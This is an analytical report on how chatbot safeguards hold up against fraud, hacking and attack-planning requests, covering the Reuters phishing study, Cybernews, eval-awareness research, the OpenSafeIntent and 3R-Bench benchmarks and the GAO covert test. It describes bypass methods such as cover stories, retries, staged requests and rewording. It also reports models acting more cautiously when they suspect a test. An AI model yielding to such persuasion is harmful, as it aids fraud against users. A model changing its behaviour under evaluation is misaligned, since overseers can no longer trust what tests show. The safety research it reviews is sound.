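In September 2025, Reuters published *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, an investigation in which reporters openly asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) for emails that would deceive older people.

Five of the six chatbots mostly refused when a request made the fraudulent purpose clear. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote a phishing email and added a warning not to use it. The other five also produced deceptive emails after mild persuasion or a simple cover story. Gemini even wrote a phishing email when plainly asked for one, and labelled it educational. Google retrained Gemini after hearing from Reuters, so that result describes an earlier version.

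GPT-5, then new, first declined, saying the emails would be a scam. When the reporter politely asked again, it wrote three fundraising emails for a fictional charity, with places to insert links, and described them as ethical. The emails would have worked as well for a fake charity as for a real one, though a grader might call the response reframing because the model had presented the task as legitimate. Fraud is harder to judge from content than hacking is, because a fraudulent message can be identical to a legitimate one.

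The same request could also get different answers at different times. Grok refused to write an email aimed at people's life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when the reporter made the same request in a new session. ChatGPT and Meta AI similarly reversed themselves on another request, which Claude and Gemini consistently refused. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so when a request falls near a model's threshold for refusing, the model may refuse in one session and comply in the next. A user who is refused can try again in a new session, and a test that asks each question only once will miss this.

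Reuters showed that a user could get all six chatbots to write such emails with little effort, but it did not measure how often the chatbots refused. The reporters changed their approach when a chatbot declined, so a count of their successes would depend on their persistence as much as on the chatbots' safeguards.

### Did the phishing emails work?

Reuters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, then tested nine of the emails on 108 older volunteers in California. They used emails from five of the chatbots and left out Gemini because there were too few volunteers to test a sixth. They sent 268 emails, and 12 of the volunteers, about 11%, clicked on a link, according to *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). The link led to a page explaining the study, and nobody lost money or gave away bank details.

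For comparison, Reuters cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients sent millions of simulated scam emails to their own staff in 2024, 5.8% of which succeeded. The volunteers' click rate per email was about 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's figure. The 11% figure is higher because it is a share of people, most of whom received more than one email. The two groups of recipients were very different, so the safest reading is that the chatbots' emails were roughly as effective as ordinary phishing tests.

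The trial had so few volunteers that, allowing only for chance, the true share of people who would click could range from about 6% to 18%. Reporters probably raised the click rate by picking the nine most convincing emails from several dozen, as a criminal might. But Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful.

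The trial showed that some of the text the chatbots wrote once they stopped refusing was good enough to fool people. Meta AI's emails drew most of the clicks, but they also made up about a third of the emails sent, and Reuters warns against using the results to compare chatbots. The trial included no emails written by people, so it doesn't measure how much a scammer would gain by using a chatbot.

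### The Cybernews test

In November 2025, the security news site Cybernews published a comparison of six ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models. The researchers first asked each model to act as a supportive friend, which BetaNews' *Researchers reveal which AI models make the best partners in crime* (2025) describes as a way to apply subtle pressure. The comparison therefore did not test direct requests, although the press often presented it as a test of which chatbots refuse criminal requests. Its results may overstate how readily the models would help someone who simply asked.

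The researchers gave each trial one minute, long enough for a few exchanges, and scored it as full compliance, partial compliance or refusal, according to TechRadar's *Can top AI tools be bullied into malicious work?*. BetaNews reports that ChatGPT-4o gave the most unsafe help with financial fraud, followed by Gemini Pro 2.5. The Claude models resisted better but still gave some unsafe answers. Nearly all the models refused requests related to stalking.

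The hacking results are less well documented. Brandsit's *A surprising ranking of (insecure) AI models*, a second-hand account, again names ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro as the easiest to lead into helping. It describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the most resistant because the model explained kinds of attack and defence without giving steps for carrying them out. That would count as partial compliance or reframing under the definitions used here.

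TechRadar reports that ChatGPT-5 and ChatGPT-4o often responded to Cybernews's tests with hedged, sociological explanations, which Cybernews counted as partial compliance and recorded as weaknesses. OpenAI would score the same responses as safe completions if they contained no operational details.

The test is most useful as evidence that models from the same period responded very differently to the same pressure. Its ranking is now of limited use because the models are more than a year old, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all changed their products since.

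### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

All of these studies rely on the assumption that a chatbot treats a researcher's request as it would treat anyone else's, which may not be true. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning sometimes includes the possibility that the request could be a test.

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, measured how a model's remarks about being tested relate to refusal. They ran Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 500 times on each of the 55 harmful prompts that had produced the most mentions of testing. A second model, GPT-5-mini, then sorted the runs by whether the reasoning mentioned a test and, if so, what the user seemed to be testing.

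| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety limits | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both kinds of test | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no stated kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |
| All graded runs | 26,845 | 44.7% |

The model refused more than twice as often when its reasoning mentioned a test of its safety limits as when it mentioned no test. The increase was much smaller when the reasoning mentioned a test of the model's abilities, perhaps because following the instructions would then seem like the way to pass.

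The overall refusal rate was ten percentage points higher than in runs with no mention of a test. If recognising a test caused the extra refusals, a safety evaluation using these prompts would overstate the model's refusal rate for ordinary users by about ten points.

But the table alone can't establish the cause. More alarming prompts might lead the model both to mention a test and to refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri partly address this by weighting every prompt equally. The gap narrows but remains large, with refusal rates of 38.8% when the reasoning mentions no test and 73.6% when it mentions a safety test. Even on a single prompt, though, reasoning that is already heading towards a refusal may be more likely to mention testing.

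The result is also hard to extend to the chatbots in the other studies, because it comes from one model and from prompts that were chosen for eliciting talk of testing and weren't specifically about cybercrime. Models may detect signs of a test without mentioning them, which this method would miss.

If the effect does carry over, it should be stronger when a request looks artificial. The questions in 3R-Bench are in the words of people with real problems, so they probably give a model few signs of a test. A blunt request for an email to cheat pensioners looks much more like something a safety researcher would write, so refusal rates for such requests are the most likely to be higher in a study than in ordinary use.

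## Does a partial or reframed answer hold back the harmful part?

Reframed answers usually hold back the harmful part, but partial answers often include it. When Uppaal and colleagues put ambiguous requests to 20 models, an automated grader judged 58% of the partial (high-level) answers unsafe, compared with 19% of the reframed ones. The 3R-Bench results can't be used to test this, because Yang and colleagues put both kinds of answer under one label and did not grade their safety.

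### How the researchers built OpenSafeIntent

The benchmark has 805 prompts in 115 sets of seven. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of a request, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. For the website owner's task, the benign version might ask how to confirm that a login limit works, the dual-use version how people get round such limits, and the malicious version how to get past the limit on somebody else's site. The three versions should ask for the same kind of help in the same amount of detail, so that any difference in a model's responses is likely due to the change of purpose.

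Two language models did most of the work. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them:

1. Both models summarised unsafe prompts from an existing public dataset as abstract topics. They labelled each topic with one of seven kinds of harm and one of six kinds of help, and the researchers kept only the cases where the two models agreed.
2. GPT-5.4 added topics where a combination of harm and help had too few examples.
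3. GPT-5.4 wrote the three versions of each task.
4. Claude classified the purpose of every prompt. GPT-5.4 rewrote those that came out too harmless or too malicious, and the researchers dropped sets that still failed.
5. Claude checked that the versions in each set matched, and the researchers removed near-duplicates.
6. GPT-5.4 wrote the four rewordings.
7. Four computer science undergraduates reviewed the sets.

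The students accepted every label for harm and type of help. They agreed that 97.8% of the dual-use prompts had both a plausible benign use and a plausible malicious one, and they thought 92.8% of the prompts sounded human. Their review was a fairly lenient filter, though, because the researchers removed a set at this stage only if all four students rated its overall quality as poor.

The 20 models ranged from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small open models such as Qwen3 4B. Claude graded each answer for helpfulness, from 1 to 4, and for severity of harm, from 0 to 3. The researchers then used the harm score to label each answer safe or unsafe.

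### High-level and reframed answers

The figures below are averages across the models for the dual-use prompts.

| Response | Share of responses | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

Refusals made up the remaining 2% or so, too few for a meaningful unsafe rate.

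A high-level answer that gives no steps can still explain how a harmful act works, where the target is weak and which approach is most promising. For example, an explanation of why limits on login attempts fail may give an attacker a list of mistakes to look for. A reframed answer helps with a different task, such as checking that the limit works, so the model can be specific without supplying the part an attacker needs.

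High-level answers had a higher unsafe rate than direct ones, probably because models answer directly when a prompt looks harmless and stay general when it looks risky. The two rates would then come from different prompts, and vagueness itself is unlikely to make an answer more dangerous. The same problem affects the reframed answers, because tasks with an obvious safer version may be less dangerous to begin with. A stricter experiment would make each model answer the same prompt in every mode. Without that experiment, the 40-point gap may overstate how much safer a model would become if it reframed more often.

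Reframed answers can also be unsafe. Multiplying each response type's share by its unsafe rate suggests that about 34% of all responses to dual-use prompts were unsafe. Roughly three in ten of those were reframed answers, because reframing was so common. If models had instead reframed every request they answered in general terms, and those answers had been unsafe at the usual rate for reframing, about 25% of all responses would still have been unsafe.

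A chatbot may open with a refusal, suggest something safer and then include the harmful detail anyway. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, handles such mixed responses by scoring endorsement and practical help separately. A response that condemns an act while explaining how to do it scores well on endorsement but badly on practical help, and the condemnation doesn't make up for the instructions.

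Uppaal and colleagues also looked at why models gave unsafe answers. They showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked whether the right response to each was an unrestricted answer, a constrained one or a refusal. The researchers concluded that the model had missed the risk if it chose an unrestricted answer, and that it could recognise the need for limits but had failed to keep to them if it chose either of the others.

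Both failures were common. GPT-5.4 more often recognised that a prompt needed limits but gave unsafe detail anyway, which Uppaal and colleagues consider consistent with its safe-completion training. The follow-up question may overstate how well the models recognise risk, because asking which response is appropriate draws attention to a risk the model may have missed when answering.

### Mean safety and triplet safety

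Uppaal and colleagues measure safety in two ways, using only the three main versions of each task. Mean safety is the share of all answers that are safe. Triplet safety is the share of sets in which all three answers are safe.

Suppose two models each answer ten sets of three prompts, and each gives six unsafe answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Sets with an unsafe answer | Mean safety | Triplet safety |
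|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 30 | 2 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 6 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 40% |

Model A fails on every version of two tasks and handles the other eight perfectly. Model B fails once on each of six tasks. If all of B's failures are on the ambiguous, dual-use prompts, it answers 60% of those prompts unsafely, which its 80% average does not show. Real models probably resemble B more than A, because A would have to answer even the benign versions unsafely.

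Triplet safety can never be higher than mean safety, but the size of the gap shows how concentrated a model's failures are. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, so its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks.

A model that refused everything would score 100% on both measures, so Uppaal and colleagues also calculate utility. They rescale helpfulness from 0 to 1 and set it to zero if the answer is unsafe, much as OpenAI's training reward multiplies helpfulness by safety. GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility, at 0.56, and the average for all 20 models was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these averages because even a good response to them can give only limited help.

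On dual-use prompts alone, average utility was 0.48. Most of the loss came from unsafe answers that scored zero, not from cautious answers that said too little. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower. A chatbot can apparently stay safe while being nearly as helpful with an ambiguous request as with a harmless one.

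### Where the models were least consistent

Models handled requests for plans and procedures more consistently than any other kind, as measured by triplet safety, and did much worse on requests for explanations and troubleshooting. The risk is obvious when a user asks for steps, but an explanation may do harm by revealing a mechanism or a weak point, and a diagnosis may do harm by revealing why something failed.

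This matters for cybersecurity because much of the work is explaining and fixing faults. It also suggests a weakness in the *Model Spec* rule against step-by-step instructions, since an answer can follow that rule and still give an attacker the insight they were missing.

Triplet safety also varied by type of harm. It was highest for hate and harassment and for physical harm and weapons, lowest for hazardous substances and for privacy, and in between for cyber compromise and fraud. The unsafe rates of 58% for high-level answers and 19% for reframed ones pool all seven types, so the rates for hacking requests alone could be higher or lower. The 115 sets average about 16 tasks per type, so a few unusual tasks could noticeably change the result for any one type.

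Even a small change in wording could change whether a model answered safely. Uppaal and colleagues compared each model's answers to five wordings of the same dual-use request. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the tasks and all five were unsafe for 21%. For another 25%, the model answered some wordings safely and others unsafely.

Some of these changes may have been due to chance, because the researchers ran the commercially hosted models at their default settings, which normally allow different answers to the same prompt. Wording also affected how useful the answers were. GPT-5.4's utility typically varied by 0.27 across the five wordings but by only 0.08 among its safe answers, so most of the variation came from answers switching between safe and unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6's varied by 0.32 overall and 0.23 among safe answers, so rephrasing a question could make even a safe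 reply much less helpful.

### Generated prompts and model graders

GPT-5.4 wrote the benchmark's prompts and ranked first for utility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered the prompts and graded every answer, including its own, and tied for second. Both are among the stronger models in the group and might have done well without these roles, but their rankings deserve little weight. The comparison between high-level and reframed answers is less affected because it averages over 20 models from several companies.

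Generated prompts may also look more like tests than real questions do. If models behave more cautiously when they suspect a test, as Zhuang and Aranguri's results suggest, the unsafe rates could be too low.

The grader, Claude, is a bigger concern. To check it, the four students scored Llama 3.3 70B's answers to 120 prompts. Across all the prompts, Claude's harm scores differed from the students' average by 0.38 points on the scale from 0 to 3. A single student typically differed from the other three by 0.36 points, and Uppaal and colleagues describe the harm grading as close to human level.

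For dual-use prompts, however, Claude's grading error rose to 0.78 points, compared with 0.56 for a student, and its scores were 0.71 points too low on average. Claude was therefore most lenient on the prompts that matter most here, and their true unsafe rates may be higher than published.

Reframed answers are probably safer than high-level ones. Leniency alone seems unlikely to explain the difference. For the unsafe rate of reframed answers to reach 58%, Claude would have had to wrongly pass nearly half of the ones it called safe, while making no such mistakes on high-level answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because the students weren't security specialists and checked the answers of only one model.

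### Which response do users prefer?

Users like partial answers better than any kind of refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States rate eight chatbot responses each. The questions covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each category, participants saw two neutrally worded questions and imagined a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. With a question about preventing network intrusions, for example, a participant might imagine being an IT worker protecting a company or someone hoping to break into one.

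GPT-4o wrote the responses in advance. One group of participants got full compliance when their motive was harmless and a restricted response when it was malicious. The other group got the reverse. Each participant saw all four restricted responses once.

The table shows average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, estimated from the published effects. Higher scores are better, except in the frustration column.

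| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Refusal without one | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Partial compliance raised frustration by 1.1 points over full compliance, while a bare refusal raised it by almost 2.9.

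Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer that doesn't mention that anything was left out, yet participants rated it about as transparent as a refusal that gave reasons. A security worker who received such an answer might think it was complete and overlook a real problem.

The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall. Zheng and colleagues report that people who imagined a malicious motive reacted worse to restricted responses than people who imagined a harmless one, but their analysis can't establish this. Their regression includes a separate term for whether the response suited the motive, which is already completely determined by the motive and the type of response, so there is no unique way to divide the effect between the terms. Adding the terms together avoids this problem, and the difference is then slightly in the opposite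 direction. Compared with full compliance, a partial answer lowered satisfaction by about 1.6 points for people who imagined a harmless motive and 1.3 points for those who imagined a malicious one.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine models from 2025 or earlier used partial compliance less often than other restricted responses. Reward models often ranked it lowest of the four. The researchers see this as a gap between training and what users want, and they recommend partial compliance to keep users both satisfied and safe.

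The safety half of that recommendation needs more support. The study's queries were mild, and the researchers screened every response for harmful content. One query asked about the benefits of a balanced diet, so a vague answer could not reveal anything dangerous. The closest match to this kind of partial compliance in *OpenSafeIntent* is a high-level answer. On the riskier requests in that paper, high-level answers were unsafe about three times as often as reframed ones. Users preferred full compliance to any other response, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, so their preferences are a poor guide to safety.

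Users might still like the safer response too. Redirection scored poorly, but it differs from reframing. In this study, it meant declining the request and then suggesting related information, which would often count as a refusal under the definitions used here. No participant rated an answer that gave concrete help with a safer task without apologizing. Such an answer might well score higher than redirection, because it would give people usable help without first turning them down.

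## Why does a chatbot refuse at first and comply later?

A refusal applies only to the message it answers. When the user writes again, the model receives the conversation so far, including its own replies, and generates a new answer from all of it. Earlier messages can therefore change how helpful the next answer is, even if the request stays the same.

To measure this, Yang and colleagues put invented conversations before the 3R-Bench questions they gave the eight models. They prepared both sides of each conversation in advance and kept the text fixed, so a model's real answers never changed what came next.

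### How an earlier answer affects the next one

In one experiment, the invented history showed the assistant either accepting or refusing a request, and the user then repeated the request word for word. Testing 50 ambiguous questions on eight models gave 400 matched cases. "Partial" again includes reframed answers.

| What came before the request | Refused | Partial | Complied | Blocked | Full compliance |
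|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 76 | 301 | 14 | 75.3% |
| An earlier refusal | 35 | 128 | 231 | 6 | 57.8% |
| An earlier acceptance | 7 | 57 | 324 | 12 | 81.0% |

An earlier refusal made the models more cautious, mostly by turning full answers into partial ones. They gave 70 fewer full answers, 52 more partial ones and 26 more refusals than when asked directly. The earlier refusal had almost no effect on harmless requests, and the models still complied fully with 397 of 400.

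An earlier refusal lowered full compliance by 17.5 percentage points, while an earlier acceptance raised it by only about 6. Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal has the stronger effect, but acceptance had less room to make a difference because the models already complied fully three times out of four. In relative terms the two effects were about equal, since an earlier refusal cut full answers by 23% and an earlier acceptance cut all other outcomes by 23%.

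The increase after an acceptance is also less certain, because it did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 questions and five models, collecting three answers each time. Full compliance was 93.0% for direct requests, 90.0% after an acceptance and 74.3% after a refusal, so the fall after a refusal did appear again.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that complied less after an acceptance than after a refusal. MiniMax M2.5 came closest to refusing first and complying later. It refused eight of the 50 questions when asked directly and none after an acceptance. It also refused the high-risk forum question about login limits when asked directly, but complied fully when the history showed an earlier acceptance.

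Models complied more often after accepting a request than after refusing one, even when the accepted request was unrelated. In a separate test on 20 ambiguous questions, they complied fully in 42% of cases after a refusal, 68% after the assistant had helped with an unrelated routine request, and 77% after it had accepted the question itself. So 26 points of the 35-point gap between a refused and an accepted history appeared even when the history contained no answer to the question. Models trained to continue a text would be expected to behave this way. However, some or all of the 26-point difference may come from the refusal, so the comparison can't establish that unrelated help makes a model more permissive than it would be in an empty conversation.

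These figures also don't measure how often a model complies after a real refusal. The models refused only nine of the 400 direct requests, so most of the invented refusals preceded questions that the models would have answered. A real refusal, unlike an invented one, is evidence that the request is near or past the model's limit. In the Reuters test, GPT-5 itself refused at first but wrote the emails when the reporter politely asked again.

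### Breaking a task into stages

A user can also split a task into smaller requests, hoping each will look harmless. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this with the same 75 questions they had used for direct requests. Their invented conversations worked through each task in stages and ended with a request for more help.

Full compliance fell from 74.2% (445 of 600 cases) to 57.2% (343). It fell from 199 to 180 out of 200 for benign questions, from 144 to 99 for ambiguous ones and from 102 to 64 for high-risk ones.

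The table shows how each model's number of full answers changed compared with direct requests.

| Model | After a refusal (of 50) | After an acceptance (of 50) | After a staged conversation (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −10 | +1 | −35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −8 | −12 | −47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −6 | +5 | +15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4 | +4 | +7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −13 | +3 | −3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −8 | +11 | −31 |
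| GLM-5 | −19 | +9 | −6 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| All models | −70 | +23 | −102 |

Opus, Sonnet and MiniMax account for all of the net fall in compliance in staged conversations. Compliance by Luna, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next fell so little that chance could explain it, while Sol and Terra complied more often.

Provider blocks explain much of the increase for Sol and Terra. OpenAI blocked 29 of the direct requests to these two models but none of the staged ones. Yang and colleagues also give totals without the blocked cases. Subtracting these from the full totals shows that 14 of the 29 blocked requests got a full answer in the staged version, which accounts for most of the 22 extra full answers. So the increase probably came mainly from OpenAI's automated checks letting the staged requests through, and the models themselves may have been only slightly more willing to help.

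The fall in the other models is harder to explain. The longer conversation may have made the overall purpose clearer. Of the answers that changed from full compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed fully compliant. But the researchers chose their search terms after seeing the results, and the models also became less helpful with benign questions, which had no harmful purpose to recognise.

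The final request in the staged version may also have been more demanding. It asked for another proof of concept (a practical demonstration), while the direct version contained only the person's original question, which might ask whether something was possible. A model might reasonably explain a technique but decline to demonstrate it.

In a variant of the staged conversation, the user said that the previous attempt had not worked. This had no consistent effect. Full compliance was 60.3%, slightly higher than in the ordinary staged version, but in a smaller repeat of the experiment it was 29.3%, compared with 39.0% for the ordinary version. Direct requests in that repeat had a much higher rate of full compliance, at 78.0%.

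Splitting up a task may still be useful to an attacker. The researchers graded only the last answer and had supplied the earlier ones themselves. In a real conversation, the user might already have what they wanted before the model refused.

### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, tried to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Their scenarios were an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and a physical attack on the electrical grid. Neither involved hacking, malware or online fraud, so the results can't be used to estimate how often chatbots help with cybercrime. But they show what persistent users could get from chatbots that had refused them.

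GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that the investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators got past the safeguards with common bypass techniques, and each platform produced usable attack-planning information in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which results.

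Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that both platforms in the explosives scenario refused at first but eventually provided the information. One platform in the grid scenario refused part of a request but later answered it. Both grid platforms also removed some information after providing it, which would do little to stop a user who had already read or copied it.

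The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and expert interviews. They judged the plans "largely viable" but found errors, including inaccurate maps and a date that didn't match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. IBTimes UK notes that GAO did not test every instruction and assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

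All four companies now have newer models than the ones GAO tested. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists those as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches. Without that comparison, the test couldn't measure "uplift", or how much a tool adds to what someone could do without it. GAO accepted that such a comparison would have value, but replied that its investigation had not set out to measure whether chatbots make planning faster.

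That reply weakens one of GAO's own claims. In its summary, GAO concedes that the information wasn't new but says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The investigators measured how long the platforms took, but they had no comparison group to show that planning without them takes weeks or months.

According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO accepted some of Anthropic's other criticisms, agreeing that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. Each chatbot faced only one of the two scenarios, so a difference between two chatbots could be due to the scenarios rather than the safeguards.

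OpenAI questioned where the details in the plans had come from. The question is fair, because MeriTalk reports that the investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. That shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much of the finished plan the chatbot contributed.

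Of the other two companies, Google said that GAO had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had since strengthened its safeguards. The company also said that it applies different moderation policies to different users, and that GAO's paid US accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. If so, someone using a free or foreign account might have met stricter checks.

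In its own test, OpenAI sent GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses it had reviewed. Astra generally refused more often and offered more safe alternatives. OpenAI said that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. IBTimes UK points out that GAO did not independently verify these results in its report.

The replay is reasonable evidence that Astra handles those requests better. It doesn't show that the investigators would have failed against Astra, because they could have changed their approach when it refused.

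Newer models don't always resist bypasses better. In a passage from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted when the two new models refuse high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI found the problem before release, but a replay of old prompts might have missed it.

### Fixed scripts and people who adapt

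The two tests seem to conflict. In 3R-Bench, an earlier refusal made further help less likely, and so did a staged conversation. In the GAO test, the investigators met refusals at first but still got what they wanted from every platform.

Much of the difference between scripted tests and human users comes from how they respond to a refusal. A fixed script continues the same way whatever the model does, so it can measure the effect of one particular conversation. A person can read the reply and change an approach that isn't working. A refusal can therefore make the model's next answer more cautious on average, even though a determined user eventually finds a request that works.

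The tests also measure success differently. Yang and colleagues report the share of individual answers that fully comply. GAO asked whether its investigators had usable information by the end, so a test could succeed despite dozens of refusals if a few answers were useful enough.

For example, one company, which FedScoop does not name, told GAO that about a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third redirected the investigators to something safer. GAO's Kevin Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", but added that his team still got the harmful information it wanted. If the three responses that OpenAI faulted were among the 325 it reviewed, they made up less than 1% of that set, so a safety score based on the average response would be excellent.

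The tests also used different kinds of requests. The 3R-Bench questions were mostly about ordinary security problems, whereas GAO's investigators sought help with violence, which chatbots are much more likely to refuse. Neither test measures how often a user who adapts their requests could get cybercrime help from the latest models. Still, the GAO result is a reason not to assume that a chatbot will keep refusing. A later section describes an attacker who kept going after refusals in a breach of Mexican government systems.

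OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate evaluations for fixed bypass attempts and for attempts that continue over several messages. A good score on the fixed attempts is weak evidence of how the model would handle someone who adjusts their requests based on its answers.

Persistence can also work because a model has little but a request's wording to judge it by, so rewording a refused request to look more innocent may get a different answer. In a separate background paper on misuse, GAO cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, among others, as finding that no AI system can be fully secured.

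### How small failure rates add up

Even a low failure rate can leave a good chance of success for someone who makes many attempts. Suppose that a safeguard fails on 2% of attempts and that every attempt is independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on the next. The chance that the safeguard holds every time in 100 attempts is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The chance that it fails at least once is therefore:

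1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87, or 87%

The same calculation gives the following results for other failure rates and numbers of attempts.

| Attempts | 2% failure rate | 0.5% failure rate | 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 10% |
| 300 | More than 99% | 78% | 26% |

Cutting the failure rate from 2% to 0.1% makes a large difference, but someone who makes 300 attempts would still have about a one in four chance of succeeding at least once.

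Real attempts aren't independent, however. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. When Yang and colleagues repeated requests under the same conditions, the answers changed between full compliance and some other outcome only about 5% to 13% of the time.

An average failure rate can hide large differences between requests. If 90 out of 100 harmful requests never work and the other ten work 20% of the time, the average failure rate is 2%. Someone who picks one of these requests at random and repeats it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of success. If every request worked 2% of the time, that chance would be about 87%, which is the most that a 2% average can produce when a person only repeats the same request. Repeating it in the same conversation may work even less well, since earlier refusals tend to make the next answer more cautious.

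A person who adapts can do better than 87%. Suppose each of their first 50 attempts has a 2% chance of success, and what they learn raises that to 5% for each of the next 50. Their overall chance is then about 97%. The investigators in the GAO test could adapt in this way, because they could base each new request on earlier replies.

The number of attempts also depends on how long the provider lets the user continue, so account monitoring matters. If each attempt again has a 2% chance of success, but the provider has a 5% chance of suspending the account after each failure, the user's chance of success over up to 100 attempts falls from 87% to about 29%. The model is no more likely to refuse each request than before, but the user usually loses the account before an attempt succeeds.

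The 5% figure is invented, and a suspended user may be able to open another account. Monitoring also has to work quickly. According to IBTimes UK, one company suspended a GAO investigator's account only after the testing had ended.

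## Does claiming to be a security professional change the answer?

Saying that the work is authorised can make a chatbot more or less willing to help, depending on the model and on how the user presents the claim. Tests have found both effects in models from several companies, although under OpenAI's rules the claim should make little difference.

### Student defenders who mentioned their role

In the student competition data, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests containing a sign of authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. All the students had permission to defend their systems, so any claims they made about their role were true.

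The researchers then removed the signs of authorisation from refused requests while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may lead the model to treat the request as sensitive, or that the model may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make false ones.

Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the effect is thin. The published rates imply that only about 100 to 150 of the 2,390 requests contained a sign of authorisation, so the rewording changed the outcome for roughly ten of them. The study's most dramatic figure is a 50.0% refusal rate for requests that combined a sign of authorisation with a word such as "exploit", compared with 28.7% for requests with such a word alone. The percentages suggest that the 50.0% represents five refusals out of ten requests.

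Campbell and colleagues identified signs of authorisation by searching for eleven terms. Some, such as "blue team" (a name for defenders), suggest a claim about the user's role, but others, such as "our network" and "competition", are much vaguer. The word "authorized" would also match a question about which users are authorised to log in.

The students may also have been more likely to explain themselves when their request sounded dangerous, in which case the models could have been responding to the request and not the explanation. The rewording test partly addresses this problem because it keeps the task the same. The rate after rewording was still about two percentage points higher than for the other requests, which suggests that the tasks also differed a little.

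But if the researchers reran only the refused requests in the rewording test, the refusal rate could only stay the same or fall. Chatbots vary their answers, so some of those requests might have succeeded on a second try with the same wording. A fair comparison would rerun the original requests as well. In the one rewritten example that the researchers published, the user still mentions a cybersecurity challenge, so the rewriting did not remove all of the reassuring context.

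The three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) also predate safe completion, so current ones may handle the same claims differently.

### Evidence from legal work

A better-controlled study found the same effect when the user claimed to be a lawyer. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 harmless questions that touched on subjects such as violence and crime. They asked each question with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or worked for a national supreme court, and they used a setting that largely removes random variation between answers.

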